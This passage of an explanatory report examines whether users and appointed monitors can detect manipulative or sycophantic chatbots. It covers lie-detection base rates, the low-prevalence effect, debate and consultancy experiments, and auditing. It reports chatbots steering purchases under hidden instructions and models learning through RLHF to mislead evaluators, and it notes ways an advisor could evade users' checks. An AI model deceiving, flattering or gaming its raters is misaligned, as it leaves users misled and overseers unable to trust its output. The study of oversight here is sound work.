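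User feedback therefore both hid the problem and helped to reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive, but the abruptness of the change probably helped. Anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare its new behaviour with the old, and could see online that strangers were getting the same extravagant praise. Users of a chatbot that had always favoured one hotel would have no earlier behaviour to compare.

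### Users who detect sycophancy

Some users investigate for themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, dating from July to December 2025. Some users had noticed that replies opened with stock praise such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". One tested ChatGPT by giving it weak startup ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked several chatbots the same question, or noticed that the answer changed depending on how they asked.

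Many users noticed the sycophancy and tried to correct it, for instance by telling the chatbot to take on a more critical persona. But some who were isolated or coping with trauma noticed it and had no complaint, because they wanted the affirmation and sought it out.

The study shows that ordinary users can detect sycophancy, but not how many do. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to appear. They searched only one forum, whose members choose whether to post. They also had no independent check on whether a chatbot had been sycophantic in a given case, and a chatbot that contradicts itself may be unreliable rather than sycophantic.

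A manipulative advisor could also defeat some of the users' methods more easily than others. A developer could remove the words "Beautiful" and "Perfect" from a chatbot's replies without making it less likely to select evidence that suits the user. Users could still expose this bias by giving the chatbot a bad idea or asking another source.

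## What do low rates of suspicion imply for using lay people as monitors?

People who notice a manipulative advisor and report it act as monitors, whether they are appointed by a company or are annoyed customers. Most users never do this, but the few reports that do arrive could still protect other users if they were usually right, or if there were enough of them to reveal a pattern.

### What one report is worth

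In a hypothetical group of 10,000 advisors with one client each, 100 advisors are manipulative. In the laboratory, people correctly identify 47% of strangers' lies and mistake 39% of truths for lies. If the clients judge their advisors equally well, they will accuse 47 of the 100 manipulative advisors and 3,861 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of these 3,908 accusations, 47 are correct, or 1.2%.

That percentage is the positive predictive value, which Bayes' rule gives for any base rate:

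positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

(0.01 × 0.47) ÷ (0.01 × 0.47 + 0.99 × 0.39) = 1.2%

The 1% base rate is only an illustration, because the true share of manipulative advisors is unknown. The table applies the formula to other rates from the experiments and to two of the imaginary readers from the first section.

| Who judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct accusations if 1% are manipulative | Correct accusations if 10% are manipulative |
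|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge of lies | 47% | 39% | 1.2% | 12% |
| E-book buyers, chatbot conceals its persuasion | 14.6% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 13% |
| E-book buyers, chatbot persuades openly | 22.3% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 19% |
| People who got emotional advice | 8.1% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Ben | 70% | 10% | 6.6% | 44% |
| Carla | 40% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| Designers of the Paris hotel experiment | 88% | 2% | 31% | 83% |

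The figures for emotional advice come from the experiment by Sabour and colleagues and are based on the suspicions of four people. Three of the 37 participants whose agent had only a hidden objective volunteered a suspicion, as did one of the 39 with the neutral agent. If one more person had suspected the neutral agent, the 3.2% figure would be 1.6%, and if nobody had, every accusation would have been correct.

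Ben and Carla have the same d′, but Carla's accusations are more than twice as likely to be right because she makes so few false ones. Like Carla, most users are reluctant to accuse anyone, but they are less skilled than she is. Their reluctance makes their reports more credible, but it also means they miss most cases.

The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate measures how much an accusation should change someone's mind. For the average judge of lies, this ratio is 1.2, so an accusation barely raises the odds that the advisor is manipulative. If 1% of advisors are manipulative, the ratio would have to be 99 for an accusation to be right half the time. To reach that ratio, someone who caught half of all manipulative advisors could wrongly accuse no more than about one honest advisor in 200.

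Details can make a report more useful. In the e-book experiment, detection accuracy, which also required naming the right books, was 17.9% with the openly persuading chatbot and 3.6% with the neutral one. If a shop asked customers which product the chatbot had favoured and checked their answers against its list of sponsors, a matching report would therefore be about five times as likely with a persuading chatbot as with a neutral one, instead of twice as likely. An outsider would first need to obtain the list.

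Silence is even less informative than an accusation. If a buyer reports no bias, the chance that her chatbot was openly persuading her falls only from 1% to 0.87%. An absence of complaints gives an organisation almost no evidence that the advice is honest.

### What many reports can show together

A single report from an e-book buyer means little, but a difference in the rate of reports could reveal steering. Suppose a shop runs two versions of its service and asks every user about bias. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 14.6% of people reported bias when the chatbot concealed its persuasion, compared with 11.7% of those who used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. Statisticians commonly plan a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of users each version then needs is approximately:

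n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

7.85 × (0.125 + 0.103) ÷ 0.029² = about 2,130

p₁ and p₂ are the two reporting rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. With about 400 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect this difference reliably, and it was not statistically significant. A busy shop could get enough answers in a day.

The neutral chatbot is a better comparison than the search engine, which worked differently from a chatbot. Of the neutral chatbot's users, 10.7% reported bias, which reduces the number of users the shop would need to about 1,140. Both services promoted sponsored books, which the neutral chatbot listed first, so no group in the experiment shows how many people would report bias in a completely honest service. If that rate is below 10.7%, the shop would need fewer users.

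The calculation also assumes that everyone answers the question. If only one in 100 people who perceived bias wrote in to say so, the complaint rates would be 0.146% and 0.117%, and the shop would need about 245,000 users per version. The largest chatbots have far more users than that, so their developers could detect even small differences in complaint rates.

But collecting reports from more users helps only if manipulation changes what they report. If users cannot tell a slanted comparison from a fair one, they will complain about both at the same rate, and adding more users will not help detect the slant. Pooling reports can even make an organisation more confident in the wrong conclusion. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, users rated the chatbot that invented evidence as more collaborative than the one that debunked the theory, so a larger sample would have reinforced the favourable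 impression of it.

Majority voting has a related problem. Suppose 101 people independently judge the same lie, each with the usual 47% chance of recognising it. The chance that most of them call it a lie is only about 27%, so the group does worse than one person. An organisation could do better by lowering the threshold to 43%, halfway between the share of judges who would suspect a liar (47%) and the share who would suspect an honest speaker (39%). It would then catch about 79% of lies and wrongly accuse about 21% of honest speakers. But it can only choose that threshold if it knows how often people suspect honest speakers.

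Real judges are also not independent, because they tend to agree on who seems honest. If the correlation between any two people's errors about an advisor is r, then n reports carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the correlation between reports is only 0.1, 1,000 reports carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above ten. A charming but dishonest broker would make a similar impression on most of his clients, and a friendly chatbot would do the same with far more users.

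The developer can make a fair comparison by removing the hidden instruction for some users, but a developer who added it for profit has no reason to do so. Outsiders can compare rival chatbots, although these have different styles and attract different users, and either difference could easily produce a three-point difference in complaints. Outsiders can also compare a chatbot with its own earlier version, as users did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, but only if the steering began recently.

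### Watching for something rare

Organisations can also appoint people to read conversations and look for manipulation. Unlike ordinary users, these monitors would know what to look for, but if manipulation is rare, they will mostly read honest advice. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first laboratory test of the effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the effect matters for breast cancer screening, where only three or four women in every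 1,000 have cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

When targets become rare, people searching for them demand much more evidence before saying that one is present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. They found no reliable change in people's ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

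This would make an imaginary reader like Ben behave like Carla. At a base rate of 1%, 17% of his accusations would be correct instead of 7%, but he would catch 40% of the manipulative conversations instead of 70%. Raising the threshold for accusation when manipulation is rare makes sense if a missed case is no worse than a false accusation. An organisation that appoints monitors because missed cases do serious harm would want them to lower their threshold instead.

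In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, professional experience made no significant difference to the size of the shift, but the shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing.

Monitors of advice would seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the problem for them. But after reading hundreds of honest conversations, they might start flagging ordinary enthusiasm as manipulation, because people who sort items one at a time without feedback tend to widen their definition of a category when it becomes rare. Caruso and colleagues report that this widening is common in sorting tasks but does not reliably appear in visual search. Reading conversations for signs of manipulation resembles both.

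Attention also fades when people watch for something that seldom happens. Early experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for such events, tested whether people noticed brief sights or sounds. A transcript stays in view until the reader moves on, so a moment's distraction need not cause a miss, but distraction may still explain many misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

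The evidence from phishing is less direct. Sturman and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the base rate affects how readily people label an email as phishing, but their two experiments used different participants and did not vary how many emails were phishing. Monitoring advice is harder than screening baggage or sorting emails, since a slanted hotel comparison may contain nothing as distinctive as a knife or a fake web address.

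The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, so the bursts seem to have lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target. An organisation could do something similar by giving its monitors test conversations with planted steering. It could also use the planted cases to measure what share of steering its monitors catch, which it could not learn from real conversations.

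### Questioning an expert who may be wrong

A monitor who can question the advisor might do better than one who only reads. AI safety researchers have studied this because people will increasingly have to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and a non-expert judge asks questions before deciding. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. Most chatbot users are therefore in a consultancy, which is the weaker of the two arrangements.

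Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both debate and consultancy with 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters, who took turns as experts and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges knew that a consultant had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, and they could continue the session for as many rounds as they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

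Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. If about half the consultants were honest, judges must have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time, which gives:

d′ = z(60%) − z(12%) = 0.25 − (−1.17) = 1.4

That is far better than the 0.2 of ordinary lie detection. The judges could demand evidence and check it, and they knew that half the consultants were misleading them. But if only 1% of consultants were misleading, only about 5% of the judges' accusations would be correct.

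In 52% of judges' errors in consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive passage out of the conversation and the judge had failed to extract it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage, but in 46% of the errors in debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Judges also made avoidable mistakes, such as overlooking a clear argument or ending the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

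When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who chose correctly more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues expected consultancy to become riskier as AI systems got better at arguing.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supports that expectation. It used similar questions, with AI experts that generated 16 versions of each argument and presented the most persuasive. People who judged their debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancies and 60% without any help. When language models were the judges, their accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. Persuasive skill was more useful to a debater defending the truth, since the opponent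 could expose a false argument.

The table includes a later experiment that gave judges less to work with.

| Study | Experts | Accuracy without an expert | With one expert | With two opposing experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Close to 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Close to 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
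| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The experts had no secret text to quote, so the judges had to weigh arguments instead of checking passages.

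Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so part of its gain may be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people per group, the 9-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance. Even with an opponent to expose the errors, people in this harder test were wrong more than 40% of the time.

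People did better on disputed factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Every kind of judge in the study, human or AI, did better with debate than with consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining judgments. When they took the majority view of several people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A company with several monitors might therefore do as well by counting the suspicions each one reports individually as by holding a meeting.

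Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy after debates. People's judgments were correct 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. In ordinary lie detection, however, confidence is almost unrelated to accuracy. A judge who has heard both sides may have better grounds for feeling sure than one who has only watched a stranger's face.

None of these experiments measured whether people become suspicious unprompted. Judges knew that an expert might be misleading them, and they had only two answers to choose between.

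### When approval trains the advisor

Using lay monitors creates a further problem if developers train the advisor on their verdicts. Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn better ratings. Training can then reward any error that raters consistently miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this with programming tasks and questions about texts. After training on an imperfect reward, models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. For the questions about texts, the perfect reward did not encourage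 good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

Evaluators can therefore approve wrong answers or reject right ones. They were more willing to accept a wrong answer when its explanation was persuasive, and reluctant to accept a right answer when its explanation was poor. The models misled evaluators without a hidden sponsor, because training had rewarded them for seeming right.

More recent work has tried using debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained with debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives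 a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

Keeping some monitors out of training would avoid part of this problem. If their verdicts never affect the model's reward, training cannot teach the model to evade those monitors in particular, although the model may still learn tricks that work on people in general.

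### Ways to use lay monitors and alternatives to them

Lay reports are more useful for choosing which conversations to check than for deciding whether an advisor is manipulative. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative, and its users flag them at the rates found for the e-book chatbot that persuaded openly. They would flag about 22 manipulative conversations and 1,059 honest ones. Expert reviewers as accurate as the designers of the Paris experiment would then confirm about 20 of the 22 and wrongly judge about 21 of the 1,059 to be manipulative.

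If the reviewers instead read the same number of conversations chosen at random, they would find about ten manipulative ones. Relying on users' flags would therefore help them find twice as many, but they would never see the 78 manipulative conversations that users didn't flag. A company could divide the reviewers' time between flagged and random conversations, and the random ones would also show how much users miss. A few confirmed cases may be enough if they lead an investigator to a hidden instruction that affects every conversation.

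An independent second advisor gives the user something to compare with the first. The debate experiments suggest that this helps most when the second advisor has access to the same facts and a reason to point out what the first left out. Two chatbots that earn commissions from the same hotel would agree with each other. Using different models doesn't protect the user by itself, since Salvi and colleagues found that models from five companies steered people about equally well when instructed to. People seldom seek a second opinion, so this works better if a service provides one automatically.

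Auditors can look at outcomes instead of relying on suspicion. In the e-book experiment, the concealing chatbot hardly changed how many people reported bias, but it greatly changed which books people chose. The same formula gives the number of users needed per version to detect either difference.

| Concealing chatbot compared with | Users needed if the auditor counts reports of bias | Users needed if the auditor counts sponsored choices |
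|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 2,130 | 100 |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 1,140 | 180 |

The auditor must know which products were sponsored and roughly what people would have chosen without steering. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so they knew both. In a real shop, sponsors may pay to promote books that were already popular. An auditor can avoid this problem by posing as a customer and asking questions whose right answer she knows, as researchers have done with dentists and financial advisers. The savings plans with different fees would make a good test for a chatbot, because simple arithmetic shows which is better. Such audits work poorly for matters of taste or advice about a quarrel with a friend, where there may be no right answer.

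Software can check every message and doesn't get bored. The warning tool in the Paris experiment had a d′ of about 1.9, much higher than ordinary users achieve, but it only had to recognise scripted tactics. AI judges are not always better than people at using additional evidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

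Adding copies of the same AI monitor helps little, because they tend to miss the same things. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In panels that mixed models from different companies, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the uniform panels tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong.

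Salvi and colleagues favour changing the advisor over asking users to be more alert. They suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives, let independent auditors inspect a chatbot's hidden instructions, or restrict the persuasive techniques it may use. Inspecting the instructions would have exposed the steering in nearly every experiment described here, because the researchers wrote it into them, but would miss a bias that a model picked up in training.

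### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

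The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit.

A chatbot that recommends books or hotels would not usually count as high-risk, so the oversight duties would not cover most of the steering in these experiments. Where the duties apply, training alone may not be enough. Experienced searchers raised their thresholds for rare targets about as much as novices did, and an overseer who knows she may trust a system too much still needs something to check its output against. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2025 and can cover chatbots that are not high-risk, but an authority can enforce it only after someone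 has discovered the manipulation.
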